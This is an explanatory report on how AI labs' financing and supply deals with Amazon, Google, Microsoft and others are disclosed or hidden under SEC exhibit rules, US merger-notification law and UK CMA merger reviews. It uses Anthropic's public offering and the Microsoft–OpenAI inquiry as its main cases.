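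Amazon's cap is also less strict than it sounds. Amazon has chosen not to waive it, yet the final prospectus shows Amazon with 14.6% of the shares outstanding after the sale and Google with 13.4%. The cap is probably based on a larger share count. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of about 16.1 billion. Anthropic had 13.2 billion shares outstanding, and Cape Fear Advisors calculated that it would have 18.1 billion if it issued every additional share listed in the prospectus, including those for employees.

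Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of notes that convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each, compared with an offering price of $83. Only 293 million of those shares fit under the cap at the time of the sale. The rest will convert at the end of later quarters if room opens up under the cap. Otherwise, Anthropic will repay that part of the notes when it falls due. Without the cap, Amazon would own 23.6% of the company.

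#### The trust and the founders

The governance agreements set out who controls Anthropic while its backers hold non-voting shares. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help balance profit against the company's public mission. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect four of its seven directors. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. One of the five trustee seats was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus.

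The seven co-founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which is enough to elect the other three directors. Mowshowitz concluded from the documents that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive a class of share that votes only on limited matters, and they lose it if they join a competitor. Two further exhibits let Dario Amodei vote shares that belong to charities.

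Amazon and Google cannot vote in any of these elections. Any influence they have comes from their contracts, which set when Anthropic can draw money and which delivery milestones release it. Zinner cautions that having such rights is not evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

#### The contracts that Anthropic did not attach

Rijo lists no contract among the October exhibits for buying cloud computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or for selling Claude on their platforms. Yet Anthropic pays cloud companies fees on nearly half of its sales. A promise about when a new model must reach a backer's platform, or about a backer's early access to it, would most likely be in one of these contracts.

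SEC rules may explain this. A company generally does not have to attach a contract that ordinarily accompanies its kind of business. One exception is a contract on which the business substantially depends, such as a contract to buy most of the goods or services it needs. Anthropic described its computing capacity as "a single, fungible pool from multiple strategic partners". That description supports an argument that Anthropic does not substantially depend on any one cloud contract, although a lab that suddenly lost Google's or Amazon's capacity would struggle to replace it quickly.

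### What a company may black out

Redaction creates further gaps. Item 601(b)(10)(iv) allows a company to redact information that is not material and that it treats as private or confidential. The company initially decides whether the information meets both conditions.

Until 2019, a company that wanted to redact a contract in its filings had to send the SEC the full contract and an application for confidential treatment. The SEC removed that step for material contracts in March 2019, effective 2 April. At first, a company could redact only information whose disclosure was likely to cause it competitive harm. The Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that commercial information could be "confidential" under freedom of information law without proof of such harm. In November 2020 the SEC dropped the harm requirement from its exhibit rules too, as Troutman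 Pepper's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts* explains.

A company now supplies the unredacted text only if SEC staff request it, according to the SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2*. The National Law Review explains that when staff review redactions, the SEC publishes letters stating that the review has opened and closed, but not its questions or the company's answers, and it returns or destroys the unredacted material. Anthropic's investors might therefore learn that staff had questioned a redaction, but not which one.

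Anthropic blacked out chip prices, revenue targets, units of capacity and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. Some of these redactions are easy to defend. Investors know roughly how much rent Anthropic owes Broadcom, and publishing the price of each batch of chips would mainly help Broadcom's competitors and other customers.

The revenue targets are a harder case. Investors know that Anthropic has exceeded them in the past, but not by how much, so they cannot work out how far sales would have to fall before Google could defer its money. That money was $20 billion when Anthropic published the contract and is now $10 billion, while Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the November sale. Anthropic can argue that the targets no longer matter much to investors, but this argument was weaker in October, when readers did not yet know how the sale would go.

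### Evidence from other redacted contracts

Accounting researchers have tested whether the information companies redact is unimportant to investors. In *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022) argue that the old rules were close to contradictory, because information valuable enough to help a competitor would usually interest a shareholder too. Their main sample covers contracts filed between January 2007 and April 2019.

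Researchers compared how quickly share prices absorbed new information over the 253 trading days (about a year) after a company filed a contract. Prices adjusted more slowly when the contract was redacted than when it was complete. Insiders such as executives and directors, who can know what was redacted, also bought and sold significantly more shares just after their company filed a redacted contract. Both differences suggest that the missing information had value.

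Companies redacted 23% more often after the 2019 change, according to SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023), a summary from Yoon's business school. The increase in insider trading after redacted filings also grew larger, but the delay in share prices did not.

These results are suggestive, but companies that redact differ from those that don't. For example, companies with high profits and heavy research spending were more likely to start redacting after 2019. Such companies may be harder to value anyway, which could explain part of the slower price adjustment. These differences are less able to explain the insider trading evidence, because it centres on the days around the filing.

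In *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Bao, Kim and Su summarised their study of why companies redact contracts. They could not observe bad news that managers kept private, so they used short selling as a stand-in. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply, so they try to find problems before other investors do. The researchers removed the part of short selling that other factors could explain, and checked that the rest predicted poor share returns and later corrections to misstated accounts.

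When this measure was high, companies made more redaction requests in the following quarter. Requests made when it was high preceded worse profits and share returns, while those made when it was low preceded better ones. The researchers concluded that some companies redact to protect trade secrets and others to hide bad news. The link was stronger at companies that tied more of their executives' pay to shares and at companies that large investors monitored less closely.

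Both studies suggest that the public should not assume a company is right when it calls a redacted passage immaterial, especially now that the SEC no longer reviews each redaction in advance. Neither study gives a reason to suspect Anthropic's redactions in particular. Both also measure only what matters to investors, so they cannot show how often companies redact terms that would concern a safety authority.

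### Eighteen ties, seen from both sides

Most of Anthropic's large suppliers also report to the SEC, so outsiders can compare two accounts of the same deal. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November with everything its business partners had filed during 2026. The newsletter counted each relationship separately, so Google's shareholding and its cloud contract count as two.

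Anthropic and the other company named each other in only four of the eighteen ties: those with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data centre company Nscale. In eight more, including the tie with Nvidia, only Anthropic named the other company. In another four, only the other company named Anthropic. One of these was Akamai, which runs a large network of servers. It disclosed that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it over seven years, but Anthropic's prospectus did not mention Akamai.

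Neither side's filings named the other in the last two cases. CoreWeave, a cloud company, mentioned Anthropic in press releases and an investor presentation, which the newsletter did not count as filings. The other case involved a warrant, or right to buy shares, connected with a lease. Its published value was $1.128 billion, but the company that issued it was not named.

The size of a supply contract explained much of the pattern. Cape Fear Advisors divided the yearly value of each commitment by the supplier's total revenue.

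| Supplier | Commitment as a share of its revenue | Named Anthropic in a 2026 filing? | Latest regular report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale | About 23 times revenue | Yes | None yet |
| SpaceX | More than 39% | Yes | "Customer B" |
| Broadcom | 39% | Yes | "our customer" |
| Akamai | 39% | Yes | Named |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1% | No | "a private company" |
| Microsoft | 2.1% | No | Not named |
| Amazon | 1.5% | Yes | Named |

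Amazon is the exception, possibly because of the size of its investment, which it values at about a third of its yearly revenue. This explanation is hard to test because Alphabet does not disclose how much its Anthropic shares are worth.

Other evidence supports several of these rows. SpaceX named Anthropic and gave a price in its May registration statement. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites figures from Amazon's July quarterly report, including a $50.5 billion increase in the value of its Anthropic preferred shares and $15.0 billion of funding still available to the lab. Tom's Hardware reported that Broadcom named Anthropic in an April filing but gave no specific amounts. A tie can therefore count as named by both companies even though only one discloses its terms.

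In July 2026 Microsoft reported a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic. This fits the newsletter's finding in the Microsoft row only if Microsoft named Anthropic outside its formal filings, for example in an earnings release. The count is therefore a good guide to what formal filings contain, but not to everything a determined reader could find.

When both parties disclose a deal, readers can also find differences between their accounts. Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion on 30 September, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. Some gap is normal, because a borrower accounts for its own credit risk when valuing its debt, but neither company explained the $15.7 billion difference. At the offering price of $83, the shares the notes represented were worth $152.8 billion.

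### Why the related-party section misses Amazon and Google

SEC rules require a prospectus to include two sections that could cover investors like Amazon and Google if they hold enough voting shares. Item 403 of Regulation S-K requires a list of owners of more than 5% of any class of voting shares. Item 404 requires details of most dealings above $120,000 with "related persons", who are directors, senior executives, those same large voting shareholders, and the close relatives of any of them.

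Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so neither definition of a related party covers them. Cape Fear Advisors observed that Anthropic's largest relationships fall outside the sections meant to show related parties. A director's sister who earned $130,000 from Anthropic would normally appear in the related-person section, but Amazon's contract for at least $110 billion need not appear there.

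Anthropic described these relationships elsewhere in the prospectus because they were material to its business. Item 404 would also have required it to explain how it reviews and approves dealings with related persons. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, also requires a company's audit committee or another independent group of directors to review the dealings that Item 404 covers. Anthropic may choose to review its contracts with Amazon in the same way, but these rules do not require it to.

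Accounting standards define related parties a little more broadly, covering owners of more than 10% of the votes and anyone able to significantly influence how a company operates. Amazon might fall into the second group as Anthropic's supplier and lender, but Anthropic and its auditor would have to judge whether it does. The SEC could remove the need for this judgement by counting anyone with a large economic stake, with or without votes.

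### OpenAI and other private labs

According to AllMind, OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had also submitted a confidential draft to the SEC. It said it had not decided when to sell shares and that "it may be a while". SEC staff may therefore have read about contracts that the public cannot see. If OpenAI gave up the sale, it would not have to publish the draft.

An OpenAI prospectus would probably disclose the main financial details missing from Microsoft's reports, such as the revenue-sharing rate and the timing of OpenAI's spending on Azure, because the sums are so large for OpenAI. Based on Anthropic's example, it seems less likely to include the full text of the commercial contracts.

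Labs that raise money privately disclose much less than labs that sell shares to the public. They usually file a short notice called Form D, which gives the amount raised and the names of directors and executives, but not the investors' names or the terms of any supply contract.

### Would the SEC's proposals reduce these duties?

Now that it has sold shares, Anthropic must publish regular reports and attach new material contracts to them. In 2026, however, the SEC proposed several changes that would reduce reporting by public companies.

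The first proposal, in May, would let companies report every six months instead of every three. A company choosing this option would publish one half-year report and one annual report, according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). The law firm SRFC expects the rules on exhibits to stay much the same. The public might still wait longer to see a contract. One signed in January could come out with the half-year report in summer rather than a quarterly report in spring, unless another rule required the company to publish it sooner.

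Two weeks later the SEC proposed extending lighter disclosure rules to about 81% of public companies. RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Transformative Reforms to Help Public Companies Conduct Registered Offerings* (2026) reports that the threshold for the largest category of company would rise to $2 billion. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offering price, so raising the threshold would not help it. But the proposal includes a five-year "on-ramp" for newly listed companies. If the SEC applied that to companies of any size, a lab that listed later could follow lighter rules during the years when its contracts were growing fastest.

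The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November, would amend Items 403, 404 and 601, which cover large shareholders, related persons and exhibits. Its stated purpose is to simplify disclosure of executives' pay, so there is no obvious reason for it to remove supply or financing contracts from disclosure. The proposal is not final, and existing rules still apply, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). If the SEC adopted it in 2027, companies would first have to follow the new pay rules in documents for their 2029 shareholder meetings.

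A broader review could matter more for AI contracts. The SEC asked for comments by 13 April 2026 on how to change the rest of Regulation S-K so that companies disclose material information and leave out what is immaterial, according to JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K*. This might shorten a lab's prospectus, and terms on access to models would be among the easiest to leave out because they often have no price and little effect on a company's accounts.

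## Which investments must be notified to US merger authorities?

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires notice only of large purchases of assets or voting shares, so a backer can put billions into a lab without notifying the FTC or the Justice Department if it buys non-voting shares. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, which also keeps them out of the related-party sections of its prospectus.

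### How notification works

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the buyer and the target must both file a notice if the buyer would hold more than a set value of the target's voting securities and assets after the deal. The FTC adjusts this threshold each year. It is $133.9 million for deals closing on or after 17 February 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds & Fees Announced* (2026).

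For deals worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, the parties generally have to file only if one has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard explains. For larger deals, the parties' size makes no difference. The filing fee ranges from $35,000 to $2.46 million, depending on the deal's value.

The parties must then usually wait 30 days. If the agencies do nothing, the deal can close. If either agency wants to investigate further, it issues a "second request" for more documents and data, and the parties cannot close until 30 days after they have substantially complied. After that, the agency has to go to court to stop the deal.

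Companies reported only 2,555 transactions in the year to September 2026, according to the preliminary count in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026). Failing to file properly can be expensive. The investment firm KKR faces a proposed $250 million penalty over alleged violations.

The agencies are not allowed to publish a notice or release it under freedom of information law, but they can use it in a legal case, and Congress can obtain it. If they end a waiting period early, they must announce this in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The public therefore sometimes learns that companies notified the agencies of a deal, but not what they submitted.

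The Act has no similar exception for other parts of the government. In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the agencies asked about having companies waive confidentiality so that officials could share information with the Department of War. A public body that tests AI models would presumably need a waiver too. Congress separately requires some companies to send the Department of War a copy of their filing.

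### The form, old and new

On the standard form, each party reports what it sells and how much revenue it earns from each line of business. The parties also attach the deal agreement and certain internal documents in which senior managers assessed the deal's effect on competition. If a lab promised its backer early access to models as part of a notified share purchase, the agencies would probably see that promise, but they might not if it was in a separate commercial contract.

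An expanded notification form took effect on 10 February 2025. It required more documents, as well as written descriptions of where the parties competed and what they supplied to each other. Those descriptions would have been relevant to deals between labs and cloud companies, which often both supply and compete with each other.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, sued, and a federal court in Texas set the expanded form aside on 12 February 2026. The FTC had estimated that the form would more than triple the time and expense of filing. According to the National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026), the court found that the agency had not shown this to be "necessary and appropriate", as the Act requires.

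On 19 March an appeals court refused to keep the expanded form in force while the FTC appealed (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026). The FTC went back to accepting the old form, though companies may still use the expanded one (FTC, 2026). The agencies then asked the public for examples of harmful deals that the old form had failed to flag, which could help them defend a replacement.

The appeal is on hold until 31 December 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026). The FTC said in a court filing quoted by DLA Piper (2026) that it aimed to publish any new proposal by the end of the year, but there was no sign of one by early December.

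### What companies do not have to notify

A longer notification form would not affect deals that don't have to be notified, and several common features of AI investments can remove the need to notify.

**Non-voting shares.** The Act defines voting securities as those that let the holder vote for directors, either now or after conversion. Shares that never carry such a vote are not voting securities, however much they cost. Influence through a contract does not necessarily change this. In one informal answer, FTC staff advised that an investor's purchase of non-voting convertible securities was exempt, even though the investor would also gain a contractual right to choose 40% of the board.

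**Convertible notes.** A note that can turn into voting shares counts as a voting security from the start, according to a lawyer's letter in the FTC's files. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acquisitions of convertible voting securities* exempts the purchase at any dollar value. The duty to notify can arise when the note converts, because the Code's *Conversion and acquisition* treats conversion as a new acquisition. The agencies complain that notification at that point may come too late, since the original deal may already have removed a competitor from the market.

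An investor can hold up to 10% of a company's voting securities without notifying the authorities, whatever their value, if it bought them "solely for the purpose of investment". Nvidia paid $10.0 billion for 0.91% of Anthropic in November, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If those shares carried votes, the purchase would be almost 19 times the upper threshold, but Nvidia could avoid notification if it bought them solely for investment.

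Amazon, Google and Microsoft would find it harder to use this exemption for voting shares in a lab. When the FTC wrote the rules in 1978, it said that competing with the company could be inconsistent with a purely passive purpose. The agencies are now considering whether to state explicitly that investors lose the exemption if they use their shares to influence a company's competitive decisions.

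**Interests in non-corporate entities.** An investor in a partnership or limited liability company generally has to notify only if it gains control, meaning a right to at least half the profits, or half the assets if the business is dissolved. OpenAI's for-profit business was a limited partnership when Microsoft first invested in 2019, and it later operated through a limited liability company. Press reports in 2023 described a deal in which Microsoft would receive 75% of profits until it recovered its money, and would then hold a 49% stake. Outsiders cannot tell from those percentages alone whether Microsoft had control in this sense.

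When a non-corporate business becomes a corporation, as OpenAI did in October 2025, its owners can receive voting shares for the first time. This may require a merger notice, although a Mondaq article on older rule changes mentions an exemption for some conversions.

**Supply contracts.** The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act exempts goods bought in the ordinary course of business, and a customer that pays for cloud services acquires neither shares nor a business. Anthropic therefore does not have to notify the authorities of its promise to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, although the sum is far larger than most acquisitions.

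A deal that doesn't have to be notified is still subject to competition law. The agencies can demand documents about it or challenge it at any time. But they have to find out about it themselves, and the companies can complete it without waiting for them.

### An Amazon-style investment, step by step

Amazon's investment in Anthropic shows how these rules apply together. By June 2026 Amazon had invested $18.0 billion, according to the broker INDmoney, made up of $8 billion in earlier notes and $10 billion invested in the second quarter. At that point Amazon valued its non-voting preferred stock at $92.5 billion and its remaining notes at $97.9 billion.

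The table applies the HSR rules to each stage. The share values use the November offering price of $83, and the last row is hypothetical.

| Step | Size | New vote for directors? | Notice due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor buys convertible notes | $8 billion | No | No, at any price |
| Some notes become non-voting preferred stock | Part of the $8 billion | No | No |
| At the public offering, the preferred stock and some notes become Class N shares | 1.94 billion shares, worth $160.7 billion | No | No |
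| Remaining notes become Class N shares in later quarters | Up to 1.55 billion shares, worth $128.5 billion | No | No |
| Investor chooses to exchange Class N shares for voting shares | More than about 1.6 million shares, worth $133.9 million | Yes | Yes, before the exchange |

An investor like Amazon could therefore acquire nonvoting shares worth almost $290 billion without filing. If the shares carried votes, it would have to notify the authorities before converting a stake of about 0.01% of the company. The exemption for passive investors would not cover Amazon's whole stake, because it stops at 10% and Amazon holds 14.6%.

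The amounts and the lack of voting rights are documented, but the answers in the last column are inferences from the statute and the rules. Outsiders cannot check these inferences against what Amazon did, because any notice it filed would be confidential.

Class N shares generally gain votes when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so the agencies might treat them as convertible voting securities rather than purely non-voting ones. Amazon's purchase would be exempt either way, but the unaffiliated buyer could have to notify the agencies.

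An investor may not have to file when its non-voting stock converts automatically into voting shares. A lawyer's letter published by the FTC (1999) concerned an investor that owned about 32% of a private company through non-voting preferred stock, which automatically became voting shares when the company went public. According to the letter, FTC staff agreed that the investor did not have to file because the conversion was mandatory. That view was informal and does not bind the FTC, and the investor had not known that the company would ever go public. A backer that negotiated automatic conversion with a share sale in mind would take a risk by relying on the letter.

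### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

A large company can also obtain much of what makes a lab valuable without buying shares, by licensing the lab's technology and hiring its key staff while the lab continues to exist as a company. Lawyers often call this a "reverse acquihire".

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI lab Inflection and paid a reported $650 million, mainly to license its models. That August, Google rehired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI and licensed its technology for a reported $2.7 billion. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license technology from the chip designer Groq and hire its founder and other senior staff, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion.

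Even the smallest of these payments was several times the notification threshold. But the FTC has traditionally treated a licence as an asset purchase only if the licence is exclusive. A non-exclusive licence leaves the owner free to license the same technology to others, and employees are not assets that a company can sell.

Press reports in 2024 said the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid merger review, and reports in 2025 said the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI. In their March 2026 request for comments, the agencies described an "uptick" in unreported transactions that remove a competitor in practice, and said some of these deals left the seller "intact but not competitively viable". They did not name any companies.

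The next day, the FTC's top antitrust official went further than the written request, which said only that the agencies were concerned that some deals "may be structured" to avoid reporting. According to *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026), the official said that reverse acquihires appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting. This is hard to establish from the structure alone, because a buyer may also want to avoid the seller's debts and legal liabilities, or may have no use for the rest of the business.

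The agencies are considering whether to require notice of reverse acquihires and of certain non-exclusive licences. The requirement could also affect labs' agreements with their backers, because a backer's right to use a lab's models is a licence. Depending on how the FTC drafted the rule, the parties might have to file some of these contracts with it before they took effect. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) warns that such deals are difficult to define without also covering many ordinary business transactions.

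### Does notification change what companies do?

Extending the duty to notify would mainly create paperwork if companies would make the same deals anyway. Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) tested whether they would, using a change in the HSR Act that took effect in February 2001. Congress raised the main size threshold from $15 million to $50 million, which exempted many mergers from notification but did not change which mergers were illegal.

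Wollmann compared newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies still had to notify, before and after the change. He also separated mergers between companies in the same industry from others. These comparisons help rule out other explanations, such as the general fall in deal-making after the technology boom, which should have affected both kinds of merger.

Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between companies in the same industry then rose among these deals, relative to the comparison groups. The agencies could still challenge these mergers, so the most likely explanation is that companies expected the mergers to go unnoticed.

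The study is good evidence that notification deters some deals between competitors, but weaker evidence about AI investments, which are far larger and attract heavy press coverage. The FTC could learn that Amazon had invested in Anthropic without a notice, but it would have needed a notice or a compulsory order to read the terms.

### The case for narrow rules

Every additional category of notice creates more work for companies and for the officials who read the filings. Most deals do not harm competition, and the agencies normally have only 30 days to identify those that might. A lab that needs money for computing could also have to wait an extra month for each funding round.

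NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, argues that the agencies should not add questions about AI and other special subjects to a form that all filers must complete. *HSR Comments of NetChoice on Docket ID FTC 2026 0298 0001* (Hedger, 2026) recommends second requests, voluntary letters or narrowly targeted supplements instead. ICLE (2026), a research centre that often opposes broader regulation, also wants the agencies to use second requests and 6(b) studies before imposing new duties on all filers.

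A second request is a reasonable way to get more detail about deals that companies already notify. It works less well for exempt deals, because the agencies can send one only to someone who was required to file. For a non-voting investment or a supply contract, they would have to use a 6(b) order or open an investigation.

Wider notification would also be a poor way to collect safety information. The Act allows the FTC to ask for what it needs to judge whether an acquisition may break competition law, and the Texas court found that the agency had asked for too much. A notice also describes a deal as it stands at the time of filing. If, a year later, a lab gave its backer earlier access to new models without selling it more shares, the companies would generally have nothing new to file.

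## What have merger reviews outside the United States revealed?

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) publishes the reasons for its merger decisions, whereas US merger notices stay confidential. The CMA can also review a deal that gives an investor influence without votes. In 2024 and 2025 it published decisions on five deals between AI labs and large technology companies, which disclosed some terms the companies had not announced.

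### The British tests

Companies do not have to notify the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) of mergers, so a CMA team looks for deals that may need investigating. The CMA has jurisdiction only if a deal passes tests of control, size and timing.

The control test requires two businesses to have come under common ownership or control. British law has three levels of control. An investor has material influence if it can significantly affect a company's policy, meaning its strategy and its behaviour in the market. It has de facto control if it can determine that policy, and legal control if it owns a controlling interest. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that a move from one level to the next can count as a new merger.

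A backer can influence a lab through contracts as well as through votes and board seats. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA had spent several years testing the limits of material influence in cases about minority shareholdings, and the AI cases let it consider contracts. A lab's promise to buy computing from a backer, or to sell models through the backer's cloud, may give the backer material influence if it makes the lab dependent. Exclusivity makes this more likely, as does any term that restricts how the lab sells its technology.

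In 2024 a deal met the UK's size test if the target had UK turnover above £70 million, or if the two businesses together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the deal increased that share.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) normally has four months to refer a completed merger for an in-depth investigation. The period starts once the deal has closed and its main facts are public or known to the CMA. Companies that keep a deal secret therefore risk a review long after it closes.

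### Mistral, Inflection and Anthropic

Microsoft's partnership with the French lab Mistral was by far the smallest of the five. Microsoft bought €15 million of bonds that would convert into less than 1% of the company. Mistral agreed to use Azure and offer its flagship commercial models there. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft did not gain material influence, partly because Azure would supply only a "relatively modest" part of the computing Mistral had contracted for. The CMA blacked out the size and length of that commitment, so readers cannot check that description.

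The only deal the CMA treated as a merger was Microsoft's hiring of almost all the staff of Inflection, combined with a licence to Inflection's technology. Microsoft argued that it had hired people who each chose to resign, and had not taken over a business. The CMA rejected this argument in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), reasoning that AI products quickly become obsolete without the people who develop them, so the team and its know-how could count as a business even without the licence.

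The CMA applied the size test by counting UK visits to chatbot websites. It treated ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. This put the combined share above 25%, with Inflection adding no more than five percentage points. The CMA then cleared the merger because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and competitors could easily copy its features.

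The Inflection decision also describes parts of the deal that had drawn less attention than the hiring. Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring, enlarged an existing credit line to Inflection, and agreed to have some of the engineers it had hired help Inflection temporarily. The CMA redacted all the prices.

*Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (CMA, 2024) found that Amazon's investment did not meet the size test for a UK merger review, because Anthropic's UK turnover was too low and the two companies did not have a 25% share of any product the CMA considered. The CMA therefore left open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, but it still published the main terms. Amazon had invested $4 billion through two convertible notes and had a non-exclusive licence to use Anthropic's models in its own services. It could also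 consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues.

According to the separate summary of the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, Amazon also has the right to be told first about any possible takeover of Anthropic and to have time to make a counteroffer. This could deter other bidders, who would know that Amazon might outbid them. The CMA blacked out this passage in the full decision, so only readers who compared the two documents would know what was missing.

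The same investment might qualify for review today. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 added another size test, in force since January 2025. A deal can now qualify if one party has UK turnover above £350 million and at least a 33% share of some product or service, and the other party has a link to the UK. Amazon might meet this test through its cloud business.

The CMA concluded that Google's investment in Anthropic did not give it material influence over the company. *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that Google had no votes or board seat, and that its notes could convert only into more non-voting shares. Google had consultation rights, but other investors had the same or similar ones. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon, and its supply and funding agreements with Google did not require Anthropic to get Google's consent for commercial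 decisions. The companies' internal documents showed frequent contact, but most of it was technical.

Google's consultation rights were in a side letter, a separate agreement that gives an investor extra rights. The companies signed the first version in October 2022, but the CMA learned of these rights only on 18 April 2024, during its Amazon inquiry. By then it had been studying the AI market for about a year. The CMA's published decision lists three rights, two of them completely blacked out.

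### Microsoft and OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft learned of the decision less than an hour before the public announcement. Two days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new AI laboratory. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow, and Microsoft promised jobs to any who wanted them. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would change.

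The CMA opened an investigation on 8 December because these events suggested that Microsoft might now control OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains why it could investigate only an increase in control. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA had not investigated then because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. By the time OpenAI had become important, it was too late to review the original deal. Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note in February 2023, after investing another $10 billion, but the CMA took no action because it thought Microsoft's influence had not changed.

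The CMA therefore had to decide whether Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had become de facto control. It examined the investment, the supply of computing power and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

#### Investment and the board

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had few formal rights over how OpenAI was run. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. It never did, and the 2023 agreements removed that right.

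The CMA described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events of November 2023. Microsoft had little direct contact with the board, and OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition for Altman's return. Altman consulted Microsoft about the new board, but Microsoft did not have the deciding say. But the CMA also thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support.

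#### Computing

Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier of computing for years, while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly. The CMA found that Microsoft could use this position to put significant pressure on OpenAI. The CMA also found that Microsoft had done something that limited OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds, but it redacted what Microsoft had done.

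In January 2025, while the investigation was still open, Microsoft reduced its rights over most of OpenAI's new computing capacity to a right of first refusal. It remained the exclusive supplier for OpenAI's developer interface. OpenAI could also build more capacity with other suppliers, mainly for research and training.

#### Rights to the technology

Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with exceptions that included artificial general intelligence. OpenAI kept the same rights, and both companies could sell products based on the technology, subject to restrictions. The agreement was due to run until 2030, but the companies have since renegotiated the licence.

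The contracts also gave Microsoft some consent rights over OpenAI's business. Early in 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI also discussed a deal with Apple that year, and Microsoft eventually seemed content for it to proceed. The CMA redacted much of its description of what Microsoft did in both cases.

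OpenAI changed its account during the investigation. It first denied that Microsoft had even material influence over it. In September 2024 it made a new submission about Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs", later supported by examples of how Microsoft had used that position. OpenAI may have had an interest in stressing its dependence by then, because it wanted to restructure and obtain computing power elsewhere. But the CMA did not have to rely on OpenAI's word, because it had also collected internal documents from both companies.

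#### The decision

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI had found other investors and computing suppliers, and had pursued business that did not suit Microsoft. The CMA acknowledged that no clear line separates influence from control, and it relied particularly on the recent changes to the computing terms. It decided only that Microsoft did not "currently" control OpenAI, so the decision does not settle whether Microsoft did in 2023 or 2024.

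According to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the formal inquiry began on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suggested government pressure on regulators to support economic growth had influenced the outcome. The one-day inquiry is weak evidence of such influence, because the CMA had been demanding information from the companies since December 2023. However, the long preliminary stage gave the companies time to change their contract in a way that weakened the case for jurisdiction.

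The table summarises the five decisions.

| Deal and date | Outcome | Main reason | Some terms published | Some terms blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, May 2024 | Not a merger | Tiny potential stake and no dependence on Microsoft | €15 million in convertible bonds | Size and length of the computing commitment |
| Microsoft and Inflection, September 2024 | A merger, cleared | Microsoft acquired the team and its know-how, but Inflection was a weak competitor | Paid waiver of legal claims over the hiring | All prices and the number of staff hired |
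| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | Not a merger | Too little business in the UK | Licence to use Anthropic's models in Amazon's services | Amazon's share of Anthropic's computing |
| Alphabet and Anthropic, November 2024 | Not a merger | No material influence | Right to consult and advise managers | Google's stake and two rights in the side letter |
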